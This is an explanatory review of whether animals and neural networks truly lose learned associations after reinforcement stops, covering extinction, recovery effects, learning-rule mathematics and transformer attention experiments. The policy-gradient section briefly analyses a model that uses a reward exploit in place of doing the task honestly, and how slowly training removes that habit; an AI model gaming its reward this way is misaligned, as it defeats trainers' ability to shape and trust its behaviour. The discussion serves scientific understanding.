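# Whether learning systems can unlearn associations once their reinforcement stops

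## What counts as unlearning

Unlearning is the undoing of something that an animal, a brain or a machine has learned. An animal that has come to expect food after a tone stops responding to the tone when the food stops coming, and a language model (a neural network that produces text) can stop giving a certain answer after further training. In both cases the behaviour has stopped, but what was learned may remain. *Rethinking Extinction* (Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues, 2015), a review of the field, recounts that Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who trained dogs to salivate at signals for food, argued in 1927 that the learning did remain, because a response that had died away tended to come back with time. Psychologists and neuroscientists have debated the question ever since. Engineers now face it when they try to remove private data or a dangerous skill from a trained model.

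*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two groups of mice. Both groups learned that each of two tones, A and B, brought sucrose half the time, and they came to lick in anticipation. One group then heard only tone A, without sucrose, until the licking stopped. The other group also heard tone A without sucrose, but interspersed with tone B, which still brought sucrose. After that, neither tone brought sucrose for either group, and at this point the groups did not differ in their licking. When the researchers restored the original rule, the group that had heard only tone A was licking to it again within a few trials, much faster than it had first learned to. The group that had heard both tones took as long as it had the first time, and 40% of its mice never resumed.

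Jeong and colleagues conclude that the mixed group had lost the memory and the tone-alone group had kept it. That is the natural reading, but slow relearning could have other causes. A mouse with no trace of the old lesson should learn about as readily as it did before. Yet when the researchers ran the mixed procedure again, the mice took longer to relearn tone A than they had taken to learn it. They may have learned something new, such as that tone A was not worth attending to.

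### The basic terms

An association is a learned link between a cue or situation and the expectation, response or output it produces. Reinforcement is whatever strengthens the link, such as food, a shock, a reward score or a set of training examples. Acquisition is the period in which the link forms. In classical (Pavlovian) conditioning, the outcome follows a cue regardless of what the animal does. In instrumental conditioning, it follows an action, such as pressing a lever.

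Extinction is the decline of a learned response when the reinforcer no longer follows its cue or action. Researchers also use the word in other ways. *The Plasticity of Extinction*, a review of work on addiction, defines it as a procedure, which includes cases where the reinforcer still arrives but no longer depends on the response. *There Is More Than One Kind of Extinction Learning* defines it as the learned suppression of a memory, and the glossary of *The amygdala* adds that extinction is not unlearning. The last two definitions rule out erasure in advance, so no experiment could show that extinction had erased anything. It is safer to use the word only for the observed decline and leave the cause open.

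The mice also show why psychologists separate learning from performance. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as the relatively permanent change that supports later retention and transfer, and performance as what can be measured during training or just after it. Their classic case is a 1930 experiment in which Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze daily for 17 days. One group always found food at the end and one never did. The third found none until day 11, and until then made as many errors as the group that never found food. Once food appeared, its errors fell almost immediately to the level of the group that had always found it. The third group had been learning the maze without food, but had no reason to avoid errors until there was food at the end.

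Reward can mask knowledge. In *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, mice had to lick after one tone and hold back after another. Early in training, with the reward spout in place, they licked after 96% of the first tones and 81% of the second, which looks like a failure to tell them apart. With the spout removed for a few trials, they licked after 93% of the first but only 19% of the second. If an animal can score poorly during acquisition despite knowing the task, a score of zero after extinction is weak evidence that it has lost that knowledge.

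### Four things that may have happened

When a response has disappeared, the learner may be in any of four conditions.

*Erasure* is the loss of the stored association itself. None of the earlier learning remains to be recovered, and the learner is in the state it would have been in without the training.

*Suppression* is the loss of the behaviour while the stored association survives. Typically the learner has learned something new, for instance that the tone now means no food, and this later learning inhibits the response. If the later learning is removed, or the learner is in a situation where it does not apply, the old cue triggers the old response again.

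*Loss of access* also leaves the association in store, so in a broad sense it is a kind of suppression. It deserves its own name because the usual cue can stop leading to the stored information without anything opposing the response. Psychologists have long distinguished what is available in memory from what is accessible at a given moment. The clearest cases come from work on engram cells, the neurons that were active when an animal learned something. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers gave 17-day-old mice foot shocks in a chamber and tagged the cells active at the time so that blue light would switch them on. Mice normally forget such early lessons, but at 63 days, in a different chamber, these mice froze more when the light was on. Mice that had visited the first chamber without shocks had just as many tagged cells and did not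 freeze, so the light alone did not cause the freezing.

*Replacement* means that a cue now triggers a different response. For example, a rat that once pressed the left lever at a signal now presses the right one. The term describes the behaviour and does not specify whether the original association survives, though researchers generally assume it does. *Role Played by the Passage of Time in Reversal Learning* gives the accepted view that when two cues swap outcomes, animals learn the new pairings and also inhibit the old ones.

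One learner can be in several of these conditions at once. Dunsmoor and colleagues point out that a link between a tone and a shock probably has separate sensory, emotional and temporal parts. Extinction might remove the fear but leave the knowledge that the tone used to come with a shock. An experimenter who measured only freezing would then report erasure and miss the surviving knowledge.

### How reinforcement can stop

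An association can stop being reinforced in several ways, and the learner experiences something different in each. The cue may appear without the outcome, which is the standard laboratory procedure. Both may stop, as when an animal returns to its home cage for a month. The outcome may continue without the cue. Or the cue may continue, but a different response now earns the reward.

These need not have the same effect, because each supplies evidence about something different. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and food follows 10 times, and food never comes without the tone. Looking forward, the tone predicts food with a probability of 10%. Looking backward, food was preceded by the tone 100% of the time. Now let the tone sound 900 more times with no food. The forward figure falls to 1% and the backward figure stays at 100%, since no food has arrived to count against it. If instead 90 portions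 of food arrive with no tone, the forward figure stays at 10% and the backward one drops to 10%. Bayes' rule ties the two together:

P(food given tone) = P(tone given food) × P(food) / P(tone)

Jeong and colleagues argue that animals store the backward figure and work out the forward one from it when they need to act. On that theory, a tone without food lowers the estimated rate of food, so responding stops, but the stored link remains and responding returns as soon as food does. Only food without the tone weakens the link, and the mixed group often received food that way. The theory has rivals, but the arithmetic does not depend on it. A learner that tracks either figure, or both, will end up in a different state after each procedure.

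When neither the cue nor the outcome occurs, the learner gets no evidence about either figure, so any loss must come from decay or from interference by other learning. Decay can be very slow. *The Role of the Entorhinal Cortex in Extinction* cites evidence that part of the amygdala, a brain region central to fear, holds fear memories for a rat's lifetime. Rewarding a different response gives the learner something else to do, but the learner may not find out that the old response is no longer rewarded.

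### The same events in a machine

An artificial neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. The examples it learns from are its training data. For each example, a formula computes the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the desired one. The gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and training adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a numerical score, called a reward, for its actions instead of having its output compared with a correct answer. It chooses actions according to a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation, and training makes high-scoring actions more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of data or a new reward.

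| What happens | To an animal | To a network in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cue without outcome | The tone sounds and no food follows | The old input appears and the old output no longer scores |
| Neither | The animal stays in its home cage | The old examples drop out of the training data |
| Outcome without cue | Food arrives with no tone before it | The same output earns reward after other inputs |
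| Another response pays | The right lever pays in place of the left | Fine-tuning rewards a different answer to the old input |

The match is loosest when outcomes come without the cue, because a network does not ordinarily record during training which inputs came before a reward. Dropping the old examples is the easiest case to misread. The gradient comes only from examples that are present, so the loss no longer directly affects the old association, which changes only as far as training on other examples changes the same weights. Many models in use no longer train at all, so ending the reward changes nothing in them, whereas an animal keeps learning each time an expected reward fails to arrive.

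### Testing whether the association survived

The oldest test is savings, the faster relearning of something apparently forgotten. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist who memorised lists of nonsense syllables, introduced it in 1885. If a list took 20 minutes to learn and takes 5 to relearn, the saving is (20 − 5)/20, or 75%. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, proved that this fraction, unlike simple recall scores, does not depend on how strongly the learner first encoded the material.

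Savings can overstate or understate how much of an old association remains. Practice makes learners better at a type of task, so relearning should be compared with learning a new association of the same type now. Savings also don't always come from the lasting part of a memory. In *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning*, people adapted their movements, lost the adaptation and then adapted again. They adapted faster the second time, but the gain was in the component of adaptation that fades quickly with time. The component that persists developed slightly more slowly than it had at first. Conversely, an old association might remain without producing savings if a newer inhibition cancels its effect on relearning speed. Measuring savings also means relearning the material, as *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* notes, so nobody can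 test the same memory twice in its original state.

Other tests avoid retraining by presenting the cue in a new place or after a delay. *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2026) treats the return of responding under these conditions as proof that extinction does not erase the original association, because a response that returns with no new pairing of cue and outcome must come from something the learner kept. Failure to return is much weaker evidence that the association is gone. In *Behavioral and neural bases of extinction learning in Hermissenda*, a sea slug's response had not recovered the day after long extinction training. The researchers favoured the explanation that the original memory had changed, but acknowledged that they had not tested later or by other means and that two memories might still be competing.

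A reminder is a stronger prompt for recovery. The experimenter gives the outcome alone, or recreates the bodily state in which the memory was lost. *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression in Humans* recalls early experiments in which a reminder shock brought back a fear that electroconvulsive shock had apparently abolished, and others in which cooling rats a second time reversed an amnesia that cooling had caused. But a reminder may also produce new learning. *How the Brain Retrieves Forgotten Memories* (2004) calls this a major obstacle, because an animal that performs well after a reminder may have recovered the memory or may have relearned the task. Giving the same reminder to untrained animals reduces this doubt but does not remove it. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes rats that responded less one day after a drug treatment and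 had recovered by day six. The drug might have weakened the memory without destroying it, and the test itself might then have produced enough new learning to strengthen what was left. Recovery therefore shows that some of the memory survived, but not how much.

Finally, researchers can look for the association inside the learner instead of testing its behaviour. *Engram neurons*, a review, reports memories that came back under stimulation even though the connections between the relevant cells had shrunk to their untrained level, so examining those connections alone would have suggested erasure. However, *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* warns that stimulation also changes the activity of neighbouring cells that had no part in the memory, and this may explain some of the improvement. With a neural network, researchers can record every internal value and train a small classifier,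 or probe, to read the old information from them. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, and a powerful enough probe may have learned the association itself.

A positive result on these tests is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one. Dunsmoor and colleagues observe that recovery in animals is rarely complete, which might mean partial erasure or only stronger inhibition, and that there is no positive sign of erasure to show which. Hardt, Wang and Nader (2009) tried to provide one with a procedure that yields falsifiable predictions about what happens if a memory is absent. They concluded that a drug that blocks protein synthesis, given in the rat hippocampus, had impaired storage and not retrieval.

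### A trace that nothing could recover

If a trace persists physically, but no cue, place, reminder, retraining or instrument will ever bring it out, is it erased? An early writer on amnesia, quoted in *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering*, considered whether the record was lost or unreachable and concluded, "We are not in a position to decide between these two hypotheses." Miller and Matzel (2006), in *Retrieval failure versus memory loss in experimental amnesia*, attribute part of the long dispute over such cases to unclear definitions.

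If any memory that cannot be recovered counts as erased, then erasure depends on the experimenter's equipment. The infant fear memory in those mice would have counted as erased until researchers could switch on tagged neurons with light, and not afterwards, even though nothing in the mice had changed. If a memory instead counts as surviving until someone proves otherwise, the claim that it survives cannot be refuted, because an untried cue might always recover it.

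Recoverability also needs a limit, because recovery is evidence of storage only when the intervention does not supply the association itself. The right set of weight changes would turn any network into any other of the same design, including one that never learned the association into one that had. If someone added random numbers to all the weights of a network and threw away the list, subtracting the same numbers would restore the old behaviour exactly, but this would not show that the altered network still stored the association. Retraining on the full original data supplies the association, and a reminder may supply part of it. The light in the mouse experiment meets the condition better, since the tags recorded which cells had been active and carried no information about what those cells encoded.

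An untagged littermate, shocked in the same chamber at the same age, is a real example of the hard case. It presumably carries the same dormant trace, but nobody has a way to switch it on. The evidence that its memory is inaccessible rather than erased comes from its tagged siblings. Erasure is therefore a claim about the state of the learner. It makes a memory unrecoverable, but a memory can also be unrecoverable while its trace remains. Without tagged siblings for comparison, an experimenter can report only which tests failed to recover the association and how strong each test was.

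## What the main learning rules predict when reward stops

In a mathematical learning rule, memory is a set of numbers, so researchers can calculate what remains of an association after the reward stops, whereas they have to infer what an animal still remembers. The main rules predict different results, but each has cases in which the reward stops and the numbers don't change.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the most influential of these rules in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning* (1972). It gives each cue an associative strength, V. After a trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

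ΔV = rate × (outcome − sum of V over all cues present)

As Pearce and Bouton (2001) explain in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, the size of the reinforcer sets the outcome term, which is the ceiling that V approaches. The learning rate is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how noticeable the cue is and one for the reinforcer. The part in brackets is the prediction error. When the cues already predict the outcome exactly, the error is zero and the animal learns nothing.

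If a single tone has V = 1 and the food stops, the outcome becomes 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, the error on the first trial is −1 and V falls to 0.8. On the second, the error is −0.8 and V falls to 0.64. Each trial removes a fifth of what is left, so V after n trials is 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.11 after 10 trials and 0.01 after 20.

If food returns when V is 0.01, the first rewarded trial raises V to 0.21. In an animal that had never heard the tone, the same trial would raise V from 0 to 0.20. The previously trained animal is ahead by only about a twentieth of a trial, or half a trial if extinction ended after 10 trials instead of 20. The rule therefore predicts practically no savings (faster relearning after extinction), because V is all that it stores about the tone. Under this rule, an animal with a long history of reward followed by extinction is in the same state as one that has barely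 started to learn. Real animals do relearn faster, as the course text *Resistance to Extinction* notes.

According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, the main weakness of the Rescorla-Wagner rule is that it treats extinction as unlearning, which researchers widely agree is wrong. That criticism is fair when a tone is presented alone, but less clearly so when other cues are present, because the rule calculates its error from the summed predictions of all the cues.

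### Unrewarded trials that change nothing

A cue can have negative strength. In the standard procedure for producing this, described by Pearce and Bouton, a light alone brings food, but the light together with a buzzer brings none. On the combined trials the error is negative and both cues lose strength. The light regains strength whenever it appears alone with food, but the buzzer is never paired with food, so its strength falls below zero. The strengths settle at 1 for the light and −1 for the buzzer. The buzzer is now a conditioned inhibitor, a signal that the expected food will not come.

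If the tone, still at V = 1, sounds together with this buzzer and no food follows, the prediction is 1 − 1 = 0, the outcome is 0, and the error is 0. The tone therefore keeps its full strength after 20 such trials or 2,000, an effect psychologists call protection from extinction. An observer would see no response to the pair and might well conclude that the tone had lost its association with food, but the animal would still respond to the tone alone.

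Animals' behavior matches at least the direction of this prediction. *An appetitive conditioned stimulus enhances fear acquisition and impairs fear extinction* cites experiments in which an inhibitor impaired the extinction of fear to another cue, and others in which a second cue for shock enhanced extinction. The rule also predicts the second effect. Two cues with a strength of 1 each together predict an outcome of 2, so the first unrewarded trial lowers each cue's strength by 0.4, instead of 0.2 when a cue is presented alone.

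An association can weaken even while reward continues. If two cues, each with a strength of 1, appear together and bring a single ordinary portion of food, the error is 1 − 2 = −1, and both cues lose strength until each settles at 0.5. Rescorla found the corresponding drop in responding. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes this effect, which is usually called overexpectation. Under this rule, an association weakens when the animal gets less than it expected, and the absence of reward has no effect of its own.

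However, expectations sum only approximately. If they summed exactly, extinguishing several cues together should leave less of each association to return later. Brudan, Eisenbarth and Glautier (2025) tested two such procedures on people in *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning*. Neither produced less recovery than extinguishing one cue at a time, and one produced more.

### The room as a cue

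An animal also learns about the place it is in. In *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) build on this to reject the usual claim that the Rescorla-Wagner rule reduces extinction to unlearning. They point out that the 1972 account already included the context as a cue, and that simulations often leave it out.

A new room can become inhibitory and protect much of a tone's association from being unlearned. If the tone starts with an associative strength of 1 and the room with 0, and both have a learning rate of 0.2, the first unrewarded trial lowers the tone to 0.8 and the room to −0.2. Their sum is now 0.6, so the next error is smaller, and both keep falling by equal amounts until the tone reaches 0.5 and the room −0.5. Responding then stops because the two cancel out, but half of the tone's association remains. Testing the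 tone in a different room, without the inhibition, would bring back half the response.

A savings test in the same room would not detect the half of its original learning that the animal has kept. When food returns there, the summed prediction rises from zero exactly as fast as it would for a new tone in a neutral room, because the rule computes the error from the sum alone.

But the animal also spends time in the room between tones. The room alone predicts −0.5 and the outcome is 0, so the error is positive and the room gradually loses its inhibition. The next tone then produces another negative error and loses more strength. With five such intervals between tones, the usual number in the simulations by Paskewitz and colleagues, the tone's strength falls to about 0.02 after 20 trials. On these numbers, the critics are right about Rescorla and Wagner's original rule, even with the room included.

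Paskewitz and colleagues avoid this by not letting the prediction fall below zero, because no animal can receive less than no shock. The prediction in the empty room is then 0, so the error is 0, the inhibition remains and the tone stays at 0.5. An experiment they describe provides independent evidence for the change. The original rule predicts that an inhibitor loses its power if it repeatedly appears alone, but an inhibitor that rats had met alone many times reduced their responding to another cue just as much as one they had not.

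To explain why responses come back with time, the same paper adds the assumption that only negative strengths fade. If all strengths faded equally, the tone's 0.5 and the room's −0.5 would shrink together and still sum to zero. But if only the room's strength fades, at 0.2% per time step, it shrinks to −0.07 over 1,000 steps, and the tone produces a response of 0.43 without any new training. An earlier experiment gives this asymmetry some support. An inhibitor was less effective after 35 days than after one, while fear of the cue it had been inhibiting was undiminished.

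### Cues that come earlier

Rescorla and Wagner's rule treats a trial as a single moment. The temporal-difference rule, a standard method in reinforcement learning, lets value pass backwards from later moments to earlier ones:

V(now) ← V(now) + rate × (reward + γ × V(next) − V(now))

Here V is a value function, an estimate of future reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose a light has been followed by a tone and then food, both cues have a value of 1, the learning rate is 0.2 and there is no discounting. On the first trial without food, the tone falls to 0.8 but the light stays at 1, because the tone was still worth 1 when the light was updated. After 10 trials the tone is at 0.11 and the light at 0.38, and after 20 they are at 0.01 and 0.07. This version also erases learned values, but earlier cues lag behind later ones. It only updates situations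 the learner revisits, so a place the learner has come to avoid keeps its old value.

### Learning that needs something to compare

Policy-gradient methods, which are common in training language models, need not store an estimate of what a cue is worth. They adjust the probabilities of actions directly. After an attempt, the adjustable numbers of the policy change by

rate × (reward − baseline) × (direction that makes this attempt more likely)

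The baseline is a reference level, often the mean reward of a group of attempts at the same task. Training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

If every attempt in the group earns the same reward, whether 0 or 1, the policy doesn't change. An animal that strongly expects food learns a great deal from getting none, but a policy that always produces the same action gets no signal from this update when that action suddenly stops earning reward. An out-of-date baseline doesn't help much. If the baseline is still 1 when every action earns 0, the update makes each sampled action less likely, but the common action gets many small pushes and the rare one gets a few large ones, and on average these cancel exactly.

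For the policy to change systematically, some other action has to earn more. Suppose a model can either do a task honestly or use an exploit, a trick that earns the reward without doing the task. It uses the exploit with probability p, where p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and θ is the single number that training adjusts. The trainers now correct the reward so that the exploit earns 0 and the honest action earns 1. The expected reward is 1 − p, and its slope with respect to θ is −p(1 − p). The size of the push away from the exploit is therefore:

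| Probability of the exploit | Size of the gradient | Chance that 8 attempts include no honest one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 92% |

When reward stops, the Rescorla-Wagner rule makes a larger first correction to a stronger association, whereas policy-gradient learning makes a smaller one to a more entrenched habit. With exact gradient updates and a learning rate of 0.2, reducing the habit's probability to 0.5 takes about 67 updates from 0.9 and about 540 from 0.99.

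The last column shows why unlearning is slow in practice. If a trainer samples eight attempts at a time, a group in which all eight use the exploit leaves θ unchanged. When exactly one attempt is honest, the average push on θ is 7/64, or about 0.11, whether p is 0.9 or 0.99. Further practice at the exploit therefore makes this correction less frequent without making it smaller. At p = 0.99, the trainer waits an average of 13 groups for the first honest attempt.

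A policy with only one adjustable number keeps no trace of the exploit once that number returns to its starting value. A network has many weights, and many different settings of them give the same probabilities, so its behaviour can return to what it was before the exploit while its weights remain different.

### Examples that disappear

In supervised training, each example pairs an input with a target output. For a network whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, reducing the squared error one example at a time gives the Widrow-Hoff delta rule, which has the same form as Rescorla and Wagner's rule of conditioning. *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* notes that designers of network models of learning have often built that rule in.

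Deleting examples from the training data resembles extinction but works differently. On an extinction trial, the learner receives an input with a target of zero and changes in response to the difference between its prediction and that target. A deleted example supplies neither an input nor a target, so any change must have another source.

The most direct source of an error to correct is a new target, where the old input reappears with a different desired output. A language model assigns probabilities that sum to one, so making the new answer more likely makes the old one less likely. But with the usual loss, the downward push on the old answer's score is proportional to its remaining probability. Once the old answer is down to 1%, the push is a hundredth of its maximum, so training stops weakening the association at about the point where it stops showing in the behaviour.

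Training on other inputs can also change a learned association, which researchers call interference. In the simple additive network, training on one input changes the output for another by the learning rate times the error times the overlap between the two inputs. If the inputs share no features, the other output doesn't change. If they overlap, the change may weaken or strengthen the old association, depending on the sign of the error. Interference can be severe in larger networks, but its extent has to be measured.

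Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Training on current examples rebuilds the weights those examples depend on as fast as they shrink, while the rest slowly fade. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.01, each step removes three parts in a million, so 10,000 steps remove about 3%. Trainers can also add a loss penalty that is higher when the model produces the old output, but they need to know which output to remove and have inputs that produce it.

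Even when one of these rules supplies an error, the error can disappear while the association remains. For example, if a network learns a new contribution of −1 that cancels an old one of +1, its output is correct and no gradient remains to change the old weights. The same cancellation protects the old association in the tone and buzzer example.

### Conditioning experiments on transformers

*Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) applies these ideas to the short-term memory of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer's attention layers let it use earlier parts of its input. In variants called linear attention, the layer keeps a fixed-size table of numbers, and each new item writes a cue and its outcome into that table without changing the network's weights. The associations form and disappear within a single input, so the results do not carry over directly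 to what training stores in the weights.

Designers have proposed several rules for writing to the table, and Qiao worked out what each does when a cue's outcome is zero. The simplest, the Hebbian rule, adds the product of cue and outcome, so an unrewarded trial leaves the table unchanged and the rule cannot extinguish a response. A second rule multiplies the whole table by a number just below 1 at every step. The response fades equally whether the old cue or an unrelated one appears, so Qiao classes this as passive forgetting. The delta rule, used in DeltaNet, first subtracts the table's existing prediction for the cue from the outcome. Qiao shows that it matches the Rescorla-Wagner rule term for term, and it extinguishes the response to the cue that appears without affecting responses to unrelated cues.

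Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, which has no such table. It keeps every earlier item and averages over those that resemble the current cue. Qiao tested all four, first as bare formulas and then inside small trained models that had learned only to recall pairs from their input:

| Way of remembering | Response lost after unrewarded trials, formula alone | Same, trained one-layer model | Old association left after a new outcome replaced it, trained model |
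|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | 0% | 0.3% | 69% |
| Decay | 18% | at most 0.4% | 67% |
| Delta rule | 97% | 13.9% | 6.5% |
| Softmax | 50% | 94.2% | 68% |

The delta rule formula also shows no savings. After extinction, one new pairing restored 1.06 times as much response as one pairing produced for a fresh cue, which agrees with the calculation for the tone.

Knowing the learning rule was not enough to predict how much a trained model would unlearn. The delta rule can erase associations, but the trained delta-rule model lost only 13.9% of its response over eight unrewarded trials. It still lost 9.3% when unrelated pairs replaced those trials, so the missing outcome accounts for less than five percentage points of the loss. Yet the same type of model almost completely overwrote an association when the cue came with a different outcome. One possible reason is that these models compute their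 own learning rate for each item. During training, an outcome of zero marked a question to be answered, so the models may have learned to write very little to memory for such items.

Qiao also tested for spontaneous recovery, the return of an extinguished response after a delay. In a transformer, the delay consists of further input items. Mathematically, a single table cannot show recovery if these items share no features with the cue, because they don't change the part of the table used to respond to it. Trained two-layer delta-rule models at first showed an apparent recovery of 8%, but most of this was an artefact. Some tests fell at input positions that the models had never met in training, and the models also had a general bias towards the recent outcome that faded with time. With both problems controlled, the largest average rise across 60 models was 0.29%.

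This null result is weaker than you would expect from the number of models, because a response that was hardly extinguished has little to recover. The response fell by at least 10% in only six of the 21 settings in the formal test, and five of those six showed no recovery beyond a 5% margin. Qiao later added a test with strong extinction followed by blank items, in which six delta-rule models recovered by 12.4% over the control.

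The results for a change of context were similar. Qiao trained the association alongside one context marker, extinguished it alongside another, and then restored the first. Of 21 models with error-correcting rules, 18 showed no return of the response beyond the separate effects of cue and context, but the three exceptions were among those that had extinguished most strongly. Softmax models showed a clear return of 39% with one layer and 44% with two. They had lost nearly all of their response during extinction but still stored every original pairing. Some recent large models, such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, combine softmax layers with layers that use a form of the delta rule. Qiao suggests that the softmax layers could allow an extinguished association to return in these models, but has not tested this.

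## Why extinguished behaviour returns in animals

An extinguished response can return after a delay (spontaneous recovery), in a different place (renewal), after the outcome occurs on its own (reinstatement), or after a few new pairings of cue and outcome (rapid reacquisition). These effects are the main reason most researchers believe that ordinary extinction leaves much of the original association in place. They have also prompted theories of how an animal can keep an association but stop acting on it.

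### The four recovery effects

In *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov (1927) describes a lecture demonstration of spontaneous recovery. His dog had learned that the sound of a metronome came before food. He ran the metronome for 30 seconds every two minutes without giving food, and counted the drops of saliva. On the last of these trials, the dog took 13 seconds to start salivating and produced 3 drops. When Pavlov tried the metronome again 23 minutes later, the dog took 5 seconds and produced 6 drops.

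An extinguished response could also return after rest if the dog had only been tired, so Pavlov looked for evidence against fatigue. In an experiment by his colleague Perelzweig, a dog had learned that a touch and a cold stimulus, applied together, came before acid in the mouth. The cold alone produced no saliva, but after three applications of it without acid, the dog no longer salivated to the touch. Fatigue could hardly explain this, because the cold had not exercised the response to touch. Pavlov concluded that extinction was a form of inhibition. He found that well-established responses always recovered in time, though new and weak ones might need fresh reinforcement.

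Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles reported renewal in 1979, and a 1983 experiment by Bouton and King became a standard example. Rats first received a tone followed by shock in one chamber, context A. Some then heard the tone without shock in the same chamber, and others in a different one, context B. When the rats later heard the tone in A, those that had lost their fear in B were afraid again. Researchers call this ABA renewal, after the contexts of conditioning, extinction and test.

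Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, reviews attempts to prevent renewal with more extinction. In one, rats had eight conditioning trials and 84 extinction trials. Their fear was gone after about 20 extinction trials, but it still returned when the context changed. In another, 100 extinction trials left as much renewal as 20 did. The age of the memory also seems to matter little. Charles, Moriarty and colleagues, in *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, found strong renewal even when extinction began long after the original training.

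Fear can also return in a third chamber that the rat associates with neither conditioning nor extinction. This is called ABC renewal, and it shows that leaving the place where extinction happened can be enough to bring fear back. Paskewitz and colleagues note that renewal is weaker, and sometimes absent, when conditioning and extinction both happen in A and the test happens in B. Extinction seems to carry over to new places better when it happens where the animal first learned the fear.

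Robert Rescorla and Donald Heth described reinstatement of fear in 1975. Rescorla and Cunningham (1977), in *The erasure of reinstated fear*, repeated the finding with rats that pressed a lever for food. They measured fear of a tone by dividing the rate of pressing during the tone by the sum of the rates during and before it. A ratio of 0.5 means the tone had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing. After two days of tones that ended in shock and four days of tones alone, the ratio was 0.44. The rats then received four shocks with no tone. In a test the next day, the ratio was 0.18 on the first tone and 0.34 on the second, so the fear came back strongly and faded fast. In a similar experiment, rats that received no extra shocks stayed at 0.46.

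Rescorla and Cunningham proposed that extinction weakens the rat's representation of the shock, and that a few shocks restore it. In support, they showed that presenting a feared light twice without shock before the test reduced the returning fear, giving a ratio of 0.33, while a neutral light made no difference. Bouton argues instead that the rat learns to expect shock in the chamber where the shocks occur, because in his experiments the fear returned only if the rat was tested in that chamber. Rats that feared the chamber might press less even before the tone began, but Rescorla and Cunningham's rats did not, and an hour in the chamber without shocks did not prevent reinstatement. Both explanations imply that the link between tone and shock survives extinction.

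The clearest early case of rapid reacquisition is a 1992 experiment by Napier and colleagues on the blink reflex of rabbits. After conditioning and extinction, new pairings restored the blink faster than the same pairings established it to a new cue. The design ruled out spontaneous recovery and reinstatement as causes of the difference. *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear* reports five experiments in which rats quickly relearned to fear a place, regardless of the number or length of extinction sessions tested.

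But reacquisition can also be slower than first learning, particularly when many extinction trials follow a few conditioning trials. It can be slow even in rats that show other signs of having kept the original learning.

### Two meanings and a context

Bouton uses these findings to argue against unlearning, starting from the familiar point that a response that returns without new pairings must come from something the animal kept. A delay or a change of chamber cannot teach a rat that a particular tone comes before shock. In Rescorla and Cunningham's experiment, extra shocks did not make the rats afraid of a neutral light, so the shocks had not simply made them afraid of everything.

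The next premise is that the rat has also stored something from extinction, since otherwise nothing would suppress the old response. If so, a reminder of extinction should reduce recovery. Cody Brooks and Bouton tested this with a brief cue they had presented occasionally during extinction. Presenting it just before the test reduced both spontaneous recovery and renewal.

The tone now has two stored meanings, shock and no shock. Bouton proposes that context determines which one governs behaviour, much as it settles the meaning of an ambiguous word. A shout of "Fire!" produces one reaction in a cinema and another at a shooting range. Context includes the animal's internal state as well as the room. Rats that lost a fear under the influence of a tranquilliser were afraid again without the drug. Time can also serve as a context, because many things in and around an animal change as it passes.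 On this view, spontaneous recovery is a form of renewal in which the later time is the new context.

Even if the association survives, animals may not be selecting between a cue's meanings. The revised Rescorla-Wagner models can explain renewal by the inhibition that the extinction room acquires. But an experiment by Harris and colleagues in 2000 suggests that this isn't the full explanation. They extinguished fear of one cue in one room and fear of a second cue in another. Both rooms should have become equally safe, yet rats were more afraid of the cues when the researchers swapped the rooms. The rats had learned which cue was harmless in which room. Paskewitz and colleagues' models can represent this learning only with an added feature that stands for a particular cue in a particular room, which is close to what Bouton describes.

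Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues (2006), in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, report that rats fear an extinguished tone more in a room where they have received shocks, but that the room does not increase an equally weak fear that was never extinguished. If fear of the room simply added to fear of the tone, both fears should increase.

A harder problem is that almost any recovery can be put down to a change of context after the fact if moods, drugs, recent events and the passage of time all count as context. The theory is informative only where researchers say in advance which change should matter. Bouton and García-Gutiérrez did so in 2006 by treating the interval between extinction trials as part of the context. As the theory predicts, rats that had their extinction trials 4 minutes apart showed recovery after a 16-minute gap, while rats that had them 16 minutes apart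 did not. However, changing from 16-minute intervals to a 4-minute gap produced no recovery, although the intervals differed by just as much. Bouton and colleagues call this an anomaly and suggest there are limits on how animals encode time.

### Why extinction depends more on context than first learning does

A change of room usually has little effect on the response after ordinary conditioning, unlike after extinction, so the tone's two meanings do not depend equally on context. Crombag and Shaham (2002) trained rats for 10 sessions to press a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine, then gave them 20 sessions without the drug, some in the same chamber and some in a new one. Both groups pressed at the same rate at the start of extinction and stopped equally fast, so the drug habit had transferred fully to the new chamber. When all the rats returned to the original chamber, those that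 had stopped pressing elsewhere went back to roughly the rate at which they had begun extinction, which shows that what they learned in extinction had not transferred.

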